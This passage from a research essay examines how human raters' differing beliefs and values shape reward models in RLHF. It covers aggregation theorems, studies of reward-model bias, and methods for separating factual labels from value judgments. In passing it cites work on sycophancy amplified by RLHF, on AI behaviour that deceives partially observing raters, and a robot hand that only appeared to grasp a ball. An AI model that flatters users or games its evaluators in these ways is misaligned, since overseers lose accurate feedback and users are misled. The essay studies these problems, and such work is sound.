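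A simulation tested this with two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so she thought clips ending in any corner were good. The two chose differently, but the learner recovered the same goal from each person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

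A learner that ignores the viewer's expectations, V, can get the goals backward. Suppose action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 0.5, but the clip of action 1 ends in a state she rates at 1 and the clip of action 2 ends in one she rates at −1. The clips score 1 and −0.5, so she usually prefers the clip of action 1. If the developer shows her this pair often enough, the learner will conclude that action 1 is better.

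Under their Alignment Theorem, learning r is enough if three conditions hold. First, the viewer's preferences over whole futures must follow some reward function. Second, she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after the first to the one she imagines after the second. Third, the long-run course of the future she imagines must not depend on where the clip stopped. Then, for any r and V that together fit her preferences between clips, r ranks whole futures correctly, however wrong her expectations are.

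The theorem doesn't solve the problem of the protest video, because it also assumes that the viewer's reward depends on states she can observe. She may be wrong about what the robot will do next, but she knows which square it is on. Raters of the protest disagree about what happened in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that they leave out cases where people can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows how important full observation is. If raters observe everything and choose according to a formula like Bradley–Terry, their comparisons contain enough information to determine the best way to act, even when several reward functions remain possible. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) models raters' beliefs about other matters, such as the AI agent's capabilities.

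Marklund and Van Roy found that when both clips ended in the same state, the viewer's expectations canceled out and the learner recovered the goal faster. This could still be useful for text. For example, a developer could show raters two summaries that both say the protesters blocked the door but differ in tone. A rater's preference would then depend much less on whether she believes the claim, though her belief could still affect which tone she finds appropriate.

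### Agreement for opposite reasons

When annotators disagree, a developer can at least see that something may be wrong. Agreement is easier to misread, because people can make the same choice while disagreeing about both the facts and the values. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Each puts his own chance at 85 percent, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him.

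Both men prefer the duel to no duel, but they can't both be right about who will probably win. An observer who averages their beliefs gives each man a 50 percent chance of winning. If she also averages their values, either result is worth −2, much worse than no duel, so she would reject the option that both men chose.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice despite disagreeing about both what it will do and what they want it to do. In its example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life. Others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. If an AI model wrote an answer recommending the bridge, both camps might rate it highly, and the ratings would not show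 that one camp must be badly mistaken about what the bridge will do.

This is a general obstacle to combining people's judgments. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the only rules for combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs.

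Mongin proved similar results within Savage's theory in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), a working paper for an article published in 1995. If members' probabilities or utilities differ enough, an observer who always respects unanimous preferences must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a stronger version of the unanimity rule, a consistent observer is possible only if all members have the same probabilities or all have the same utilities.

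In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin describes an insurer who doesn't know how to ask experts for probabilities, so he asks only which policies they prefer and tries to combine the answers. A developer who collects only comparisons is in much the same position. Mongin found that the impossibility of combining such preferences disappears if the value of an outcome may depend freely on the state of the world, but then the experts' preferences no longer determine their probabilities.

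Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by weakening the unanimity rule, so that society has to respect a unanimous judgment only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. The weaker rule holds exactly when society's beliefs are a weighted combination of individual beliefs and its values are a weighted combination of individual values. To apply such a rule to human feedback, a developer would have to know raters' beliefs separately from their preferences. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) instead test whether any shared belief could justify everyone's choice. No shared belief could justify the duel, because the two men's chances of winning can't both exceed 83 percent.

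These theorems concern ideally rational people, and nobody designs a reward model to meet the theorems' conditions. But spurious agreement can easily arise in a rating task. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the protesters blocked the door, and rates the harm of a mistake in either direction at 8. Tom thinks the chance is only 40 percent. He rates the harm of hiding real blocking at 16, because someone inside may have needed urgent help, and the harm of a false accusation at 4.

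| | Probability of blocking | Calculation | Difference | Picks summary A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | .75 | .75 × 8 − .25 × 8 | 4 | 98% |
| Tom | .40 | .40 × 16 − .60 × 4 | 4 | 98% |

Maria and Tom would agree on about 96 percent of pairs like this, which any quality check based on agreement would count as excellent. But if the developer asked whether the protesters probably blocked the entrance, Maria would say yes and Tom would say no. High agreement on preferences therefore doesn't prove that raters agree on the facts. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), even people who accept the same range of probabilities can also reach a superficial consensus by relying on different probabilities within it.

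Even agreement about a fact can mislead. Suppose the building has two doors, and protesters have shut both. One rater saw only that the main door was shut and assumed visitors used the side door. Another saw only that the side door was shut and assumed the main door was open. Both say people could probably get in, but their observations together show that nobody could. Mongin makes the same point with two people who draw balls from an urn. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), he and his co-author Pivato later called this "complementary ignorance".

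### What majority voting discards

A majority label omits the minority's choices, along with any sign that the minority came mostly from one group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how developers pool such disagreement determines which interpretations reach the learning system.

Majority voting also makes the pool's leaning look stronger. Suppose a developer has many pairs like the protest summaries and assigns each to five raters drawn at random from the 70/30 pool. Each rater picks the "blocked" summary 63 percent of the time, but the majority picks it for about 74 percent of the pairs. The score gap that best fits the data almost doubles, from 0.54 to 1.03. With the 20/80 pool, the gap widens from −0.13 to −0.25.

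The same arithmetic is the best argument for voting. If raters are right 63 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of five is right 74 percent of the time. Voting strengthens whatever the pool leans toward, so it helps when most raters lean toward the truth and does harm when they share a mistaken expectation, and the vote count doesn't show which has happened.

Keeping every choice, along with each rater's group, would preserve the difference between 73 and 40 percent. That would help the developer see that the groups disagree, but it would not explain why. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether the answers are genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. Developers need a similar check for beliefs, since a sincere choice can still rest on a mistake about the door.

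### A prediction about new items

A reward learned from disputed items should carry over to new ones, but this is a prediction that the calculations above do not prove. A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on patterns in the answers it was trained on. If most training pairs about protests come from a pool of annotators that tends to expect obstruction, the model may learn to score summaries that report obstruction higher. It could then favor a summary that reports obstruction at a new protest where nobody blocked anything.

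A rater from group 1 would change her choice if the new video clearly showed people walking through the door. A text-only reward model does not receive the video, and its score contains no separate estimate of p that new evidence could correct. If the model has learned to add 0.54 points for reporting obstruction, and nothing else distinguishes the two summaries, it will score the false one higher.

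Later training could magnify this. In the standard version of the last training step, the ideal result is a language model whose original odds of writing A instead of B are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where gap is the reward gap between A and B and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the odds start out even and β is 0.2, a gap of 0.54 raises them to about 15 to 1. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but a modest majority among raters could still produce a strong tendency in the model.

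The effect could also be small. The reward model might have access to evidence, such as a reliable transcript, and might have learned from other tasks to score accurate answers 2 points higher. The true summary would then still lead by 1.46 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give it an 81 percent chance of being preferred, compared with 88 percent without the bias. Disputed items may also be too rare to matter, or raters' leanings may vary so much by topic that the model learns no general pattern.

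Researchers could test the prediction by training two reward models on the same pairs, one with labels from a 70/30 pool and the other from a 20/80 pool. They would then compare the models on new protests where independent evidence settles what happened. If the prediction is right, the 70/30 model should prefer false reports of blocking more often than the 20/80 model, which should more often prefer false denials.

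## What reward models and fine-tuned models have been shown to absorb

Nobody appears to have published this comparison of two reward models. The closest experiment trained language models directly on ratings from different social groups, without using a reward model. Other researchers have tested finished reward models, which shows what they score highly but not where that tendency came from.

### Language models trained on one group's ratings

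For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering. To get a variety of answers, the researchers sometimes told it to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant rated five answers, drawn at random from a shared pool of 1,761, on five dimensions. This gave 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per answer.

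| Raters | Dimension | Odds of a higher rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men compared with women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Black raters compared with white raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
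| Black raters compared with white raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Ages 51–60 compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

Changes in odds sound larger than changes in probability. If a woman had an even chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, an otherwise similar man's chance would be about 45 percent. If a white rater had an even chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a similar Black rater's chance would be about 59 percent. The researchers tested 14 characteristics on five dimensions. Seven of the 70 results were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any dimension.

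These ratings mix perception with values. The survey defined emotional awareness as correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account. Two raters could disagree about a question of fact, such as whether a user was angry or frightened, or about how much comfort an answer should offer. The definition of toxicity covered rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups, so it also mixes perception with values, as "threatening" does in the protest example.

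The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. In place of the reward r(A), it uses the change in the language model's own probability of writing answer A:

s(A) = log(new probability of A / original probability of A)

Training raises s for answers raters scored higher and lowers it for the others. The next table gives the average differences across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

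| Models compared | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Liberal raters' model against conservative raters' model | 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness |
| White raters' model against Black raters' model | 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness |
| Women's model against men's model | 3.4 points lower on toxicity |

Each point is one hundredth of the scale. Models trained for one dimension did not differ significantly on the other, so training on women's toxicity ratings made no detectable difference to the models' emotional awareness.

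Conservative and Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Leniency could explain this. If a group approves of most answers, including rather cold ones, training on its ratings does less to make a model warmer. The toxicity results fit the same pattern, because women found more of the answers toxic and models trained on their ratings were less toxic.

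The scoring method could also explain it. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal or white raters. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 percent agreement, but that check doesn't show whether conservative or Black raters would have agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores.

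The groups' training sets also probably contained different answers. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the researchers matched these with an equal number of ratings from white participants. If the answers were drawn at random from the pool, only about a third of those in one set would also be in the other, so differences between the answers could account for some of the difference between the models. Training seven models doesn't solve this problem if all seven used the same two sets.

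Raters within each group often disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from .33 among conservatives to .44 among Black raters, and it was .38 for both men and women. The model trained on men's ratings therefore learned from conflicting ratings that were slightly more lenient on average than women's, not from a view that men generally share.

### Why keeping every rating reduced toxicity

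Ali and colleagues also pooled the same toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version.

| Pooling method | Change in toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, and it leaves one number per answer, with no record of who disagreed. So the advantage over majority voting doesn't seem to depend on preserving each minority opinion separately.

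Majority voting may have done hardly better than using a single rater because there were so few raters. With about three people choosing among five ratings, ties are common, and the researchers broke them at random, so in many cases the "majority" label was just one person's rating. The unanimous set's weakness was its small size. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers, so it would have contained only about 260.

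The study compared the pooling methods by toxicity, not accuracy, so the results don't show which method would work best for a disputed fact.

### Whose opinions reward models score highly

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. She recorded the reward each model gave to every possible answer, converted the rewards into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

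Suppose a reward model scores a question's three ordered answers 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results converts the scores to 67, 24 and 9 percent. If a group's members split 40, 40 and 20 percent across the same answers, the model's alignment with that group is 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

When groups were ranked by how well they matched each model, the rankings were fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher when Elle compared only income groups (0.91) or political parties (0.83), but only 0.3 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

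Part of this pattern may come from converting scores to percentages. If the model in the example had scored the three answers 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but the percentages would be 37, 33 and 30, and the alignment would rise to 0.93. Reward models with small gaps between scores will look closer to any group whose members are divided. This could help explain why groups with more uniform opinions matched badly, and why the match with all PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models.

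Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as that the person was born female. She tested three versions of this on 180 groups. The effects were statistically reliable but small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardized scale), and most models matched the target group better without the description. Developers therefore can't rely on such descriptions to make these reward models represent a missing group.

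Another of Elle's tests is closer to factual labeling. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text adds that the Christian confessed. Two of the seven reward models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest. Two others tended to score "unknown" highest, and one of the seven never did. When evidence is missing, some reward models therefore tend to score a guess based on group membership above "unknown", much as a human rater might make such a guess.

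Elle collected most of her data in 2024, but newer reward models have related problems. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests one by keeping an answer fixed and changing only a demographic detail in the prompt. The model gave the same answer systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male.

Neither study compares reward models trained on feedback from different groups, so they can't show that these tendencies came from the raters. A model could match Southerners' opinions without having had any Southern raters.

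### Reward models trained to recognize true statements

In an earlier experiment, described in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used labels that were supposed to be factual to train reward models to score true statements above false ones. Their four datasets contained scientific questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, making 12 combinations.

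The researchers removed the political content they found in the datasets, which was about 2 percent of the questions designed to elicit false answers and less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

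Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left. The next table gives the estimated reward for a right-leaning statement minus the reward for a left-leaning one. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
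| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause. Biased labels are one possibility, but most of the training items covered topics that liberals and conservatives have little reason to disagree about. The choice of items could matter even if every label was correct. If a dataset included more false claims resembling right-wing rhetoric than left-wing rhetoric, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to language that sounds right-wing.

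Writing style is another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could penalize those words rather than the claims. The researchers tested this with a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. Its political lean resembled that of the larger models for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets, so style may explain the result for that one dataset.

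The test can't rule out subtler effects of style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models can favor phrasing typical of particular model families, and that this preference is too closely tied to content for a simple correction to remove. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all the political statements. It was told to match each pair in style and length, but it could still have written more convincing statements for one side.

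It's hard to see how accuracy could explain why the truth-trained models leaned so strongly left on labor unions, where the two sides differ largely over values. Left-leaning statements might be more accurate on some topics, most plausibly climate change, where a right-leaning statement may deny a scientific finding. A reward model that had learned to recognize truth would be right to score the more accurate statements higher. But the models leaned left much less on climate change than on unions, although removing the climate questions from the training data might have weakened the effect.

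The remaining explanation is that the models had learned political associations from their pretraining text, before reward-model training. This could also explain why larger models leaned further left, since they may learn more of these associations.

### What the base model contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much a reward model retains the value biases of its base model, the language model it is built from. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, they recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

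For that question, one Llama-based reward model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers used 54 versions of the questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

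The base models differed in the same way. To compare them, the researchers used a version of the ratio in DPO. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it, the word's score is:

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first part of the formula keeps very rare words from dominating. If Llama gives a word a probability of 50 percent and Gemma gives it 10 percent, the score is about 0.48. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001 percent, the ratio is much larger, but the score is only about 0.0002. When the researchers compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 entries and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes.

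The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two base models, using the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the reward models narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant after about the first third. In a series of runs with a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. A model built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method may have helped preserve features of the base models.

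This design keeps the human feedback constant and changes the model, whereas a study of raters would need to do the reverse. The results show that a reward model's leaning isn't necessarily evidence about the people who supplied its labels. They also make pretraining a plausible explanation for Fulay and colleagues' result, probably a better one than biased labels. But Christian and colleagues studied single words about values, not political statements or disputed facts.

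Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the truth training with other base models, since Fulay and colleagues used only the Pythia family. They could also train reward models on randomly shuffled truth labels. If those models leaned left by the same amount, the correct labels could hardly be the cause.

### Whether preferences carry over to other topics

A small experiment looked for a less direct effect of raters' nationality. The researchers used PRISM ratings from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, limited to conversations that participants hadn't been asked to steer toward values or controversy. They trained one model per country with DPO, each on about 600 preference pairs. They then gave the models survey questions about politics and society and compared the answers with public opinion in the four countries.

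| Model's raters | Match with own country minus average match with the others |
| --- | --- |
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four models matched American and British opinion best, including those trained on Chilean and Mexican ratings. Their styles differed slightly (the American model used more colons, for example, and the British one more question marks), but a classifier could tell their answers apart only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

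The experiment is too small to rule out such transfer. The models had only half a billion parameters, and 600 pairs is far fewer than the 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to overcome differences between base models. People also rated answers in their own conversations, so the training sets differed in topic as well as nationality. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred ordinary ratings won't give a model a country's political opinions.

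Transfer may be easier when the training data contain opinions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes models trained on the survey answers of Democrats or Republicans and tested on posts about personal disputes. In one case, the Democrat-aligned model excused the writer and blamed the employer, while the Republican-aligned model defended workplace policy. The two models' training data contained opposite answers to a related survey question. The researchers chose their two examples from the ten posts, out of 200, with the largest differences, so the examples show that transfer can happen but not how often.

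### What reward models know about different cultures

A reward model can also favor one culture's answers because it lacks knowledge of another. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called CARB. It has 8,576 items in ten languages, each linked to a culture, and covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each item, the reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent.

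The best model averaged 76.5 percent. Scores varied by language. GPT-4.1, which came second, scored 85.3 percent in German but 70.4 percent in Arabic. Models did consistently well on safety and worst on the values section, which is based on questions from the World Values Survey.

Zhang and colleagues also changed some of the answers to find out what the scores depended on. Some changes altered the central cultural fact, which should affect the score. Others only removed the name of the culture, rephrased the answer or translated it. The best reward models responded mainly to changes in the facts, but weaker ones responded more to wording and language. If a weaker model scored an answer about driving in Jaipur, mentioning India could affect the score more than getting the side of the road right.

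CARB also used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, then tested those copies on other cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the results. Scores on a general multilingual test of reward models accounted for less than 10 percent, so the general quality of the reward models probably doesn't fully explain the relationship. Cultural weaknesses in a reward model can therefore reach a language model trained with it.

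These weaknesses may not come from raters. CARB takes its correct answers from cultural reference material and doesn't compare reward models trained on feedback from different groups. A reward model may score low in Arabic only because its base model was trained on less Arabic text.

### The untested step from disputed facts to rewards

There is good evidence that training can pass on a bias that raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports tests on one dataset with planted biases and another that reflected real annotators' habits. The second dataset came from 227 people, with four judging each comparison. DPO absorbed the shared bias in every setting, but the real biases concerned answer length and formatting.

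*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically that if raters tend to favor answers that agree with a user's false claim, the reward that best fits their choices will favor agreement too. The argument covers raters as a whole and doesn't compare groups with different worldviews.

Research on misinformation comes closer to showing whether reward models absorb annotators' differences over facts. *Data Bias Management* (2023) reviews evidence that people label misinformation differently depending on their politics, and that models trained on different annotators' labels make different decisions. However, those models are direct decision-support tools, not reward models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a reward model that would predict how different kinds of users rate notes on social media posts, but doesn't test one.

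As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a reward model on factual labels known to differ by worldview and then traced the difference into the model's scores, though it is plausible that the difference would carry over. Ali and colleagues' experiment supports the broader claim that a group's ratings can change a language model, but not the claim that a perception gap caused the change.

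Suitable data are scarce. Few public preference datasets identify individual annotators, and PRISM doesn't record their political affiliation. The fact-checking studies record raters' politics but weren't designed to train reward models. Researchers could still attempt a small version with existing labels. In Resnick and colleagues' study, liberals, conservatives and journalists rated the same 368 articles. Researchers could train one reward model on the liberals' ratings and another on the conservatives', starting from the same base model, and test both on new articles with independent verdicts. With so few articles, a null result would be inconclusive, but a consistent difference would be the first direct evidence for this step.

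## Ways to keep facts and values apart when collecting feedback

Developers can change how they collect feedback without waiting for that experiment. Researchers have proposed several methods that could help, but designed most of them for disagreements about values or about an AI system's behavior. It isn't clear what each would do when raters disagree about a fact, such as whether protesters blocked a door.

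### Asking about facts and values separately

The most direct method is to split the rater's choice into several questions. For the two protest summaries, a developer could ask:

1. How likely is it that the protesters blocked the entrance, from 0 to 100 percent, or can you not tell?
2. Suppose they did block it. How bad would it be for a summary to deny that?
3. Suppose they did not. How bad would it be for a summary to say that they did?
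4. Which summary do you prefer?

The first answer is a factual label that includes the rater's confidence. The second and third measure values, because those questions tell the rater which facts to assume. If the first three answers are p, a and b, the earlier formula pa − (1 − p)b predicts the fourth. When the prediction is badly wrong, the rater may have misunderstood a question or chosen a summary for its style.

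Separate answers also let a developer correct a belief without changing anyone's values. Suppose footage from a second camera makes it 95 percent likely that the protesters blocked the door. The developer can replace each rater's p with .95 and keep a and b:

| | Picks summary A, with own belief | Picks summary A, with p = .95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 73% | 86% |
| Group 2, if it sees different facts | 40% | 86% |
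| Group 2, if it has different values | 40% | 68% |

The gap disappears if the groups differed only about the facts, but 18 points of it remain if they differed in values, and the developer then has to decide whose values to follow. In practice the calculation would be rougher, because the developer would have to convert answers on a "how bad" scale into a and b, and people use that scale differently.

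The evidence covers only parts of this method. Sommers used separate scales for police videos and found that people can answer questions about facts and fairness one after the other, and that the two kinds of answer differ. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that raters report fewer features when they know a rule depends on those features. A developer might therefore ask the factual question of people who never see the summaries, and the value questions of others who are told what happened, though this would require more raters.

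Where good evidence exists, developers can check a fact instead of polling people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval (looking up relevant documents) when raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. None of these methods would show what happened behind the banner.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing annotators' answers before pooling them. A team would repeat some questions in a later session, reword others, randomize the order of questions and ask several about each concept. It would then exclude or give less weight to answers that don't reflect an actual opinion, and rewrite questions that groups interpret differently. These tests would still not detect false beliefs that annotators hold consistently.

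### Correcting or modeling what raters believe

A developer could also try to change raters' beliefs before they give feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* studies beliefs about how capable an AI agent is. In its main example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the cliff. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the trained car drives badly, that preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

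The researchers simulated this on a small grid, varying how often the agent moved at random. When it never did, labels based on a correct belief led to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels that assumed random moves half the time. When it moved at random half the time, labels based on a correct belief led to an average of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. Correct beliefs usually did best, but when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, assuming perfect control worked better.

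They then tested whether a single video could change people's preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to watch a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, watch it drift and crash, or watch no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. For each pair, participants gave a preference, their confidence and a reason.

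People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

Quality checks excluded 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used only 46 people per group and only answers given with extremely high confidence. The video may have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences, so keeping only high-confidence answers could have distorted the comparison. A crash might also make people care more about safety without changing their beliefs about the car. After the video, participants described skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated those who had seen the crash as less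 positive about its driving. This suggests that their beliefs changed, but it doesn't show that this caused the change in preferences.

Applying this to cultural differences would be an extension, because the raters would be judging protesters rather than an AI agent, and people form their expectations of protesters over many years. Still, a developer could tell raters how often protests of a given kind block entrances. If the two raters in the earlier example, who began at 50 and 20 percent, both accepted a base rate of 10 percent, both would end at 18 percent and answer "not blocked".

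Giving raters the developer's estimate of the base rate could close a perception gap that comes from different expectations. It would do less about motivated reasoning, because a partisan can reject the estimate. The raters would also share any error in it. The researchers in the driving study count calibration as honest if the examples represent the agent's real behavior, and as manipulation otherwise. By that standard, showing raters only a famous clinic blockade would be manipulation.

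Another approach is to interpret raters' feedback in light of their beliefs, without trying to change them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Some people who watched the video thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. If the developer knows what they believed, their approval can count in favor of grasping the ball rather than putting the hand in front of it.

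In this theory, a rater's score is a sum over features of the behavior:

score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × value of that feature)

Suppose a rater scores two protest clips. She believes the first involved blocking at a strength of 0.8 and no insults, and she gives it −4, so blocking at full strength must be worth −5 to her. She believes the second involved blocking at a strength of 0.4 and insults at a strength of 1, and she gives it −5. Blocking accounts for −2 of that score, so insults are worth −3. If better footage shows that nobody blocked anything in the first clip, its corrected score by her own values is 0.

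The calculation fails if she believes that blocking and insults occur to the same degree in every clip. Her scores then give only their combined value of −8, not the value of each. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if a rater's beliefs about different clips vary enough to cover every possible combination of features.

The theory separates perception from values, as the protest example requires, but it assumes that the developer already knows the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest approximating those beliefs with the internal features of large AI models, but they report no experiment. To account for cultural differences, a developer would need a model of each rater's beliefs. Guessing these from nationality would risk the ecological fallacy, and if the developer estimated beliefs and values together from the same scores, many explanations would again fit those scores.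 Asking raters what they believe seems safer, and the theory would then provide a way to use their separate answers.

### Choosing a jury and keeping individual labels

Developers can also recruit raters from several groups and keep each person's labels. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets a developer decide whose judgments count. The developer specifies characteristics such as race, gender or politics for the members of a jury, usually of twelve. A model predicts how each matching rater in the dataset would label a new item. The system then draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted scores within each one and reports the median of those averages.

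The researchers trained the model on 107,620 social media comments that raters had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. They measured how far its predictions were from individual raters' labels on new comments.

| Information used | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the rater's identity | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing the individual rater, which is consistent with what Orlikowski and colleagues later found. The text-only model had its highest error, 1.12, for Black raters, and the full model reduced this to 0.65.

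Gordon and colleagues also asked content moderators on Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyze, the share of nonwhite jurors was 2.9 times the share of nonwhite raters in the original data. These juries changed about 14 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more. This shows that the choice of jurors affects the outcome, but not that the new decisions were better.

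Later methods represent raters in other ways. When Xu and colleagues compared their own model with jury learning on five datasets, jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxicity. In that dataset, only 40 percent of annotators overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85 percent in the others, which may have hurt a method that relies on information about individual annotators. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) replaces demographics with a description of each rater's values, inferred from past ratings. This approach could easily record a belief as a value. A rater who often perceives obstruction at protests might get a profile that lists public order as one of her values, even if she cares about it no more than anyone else.

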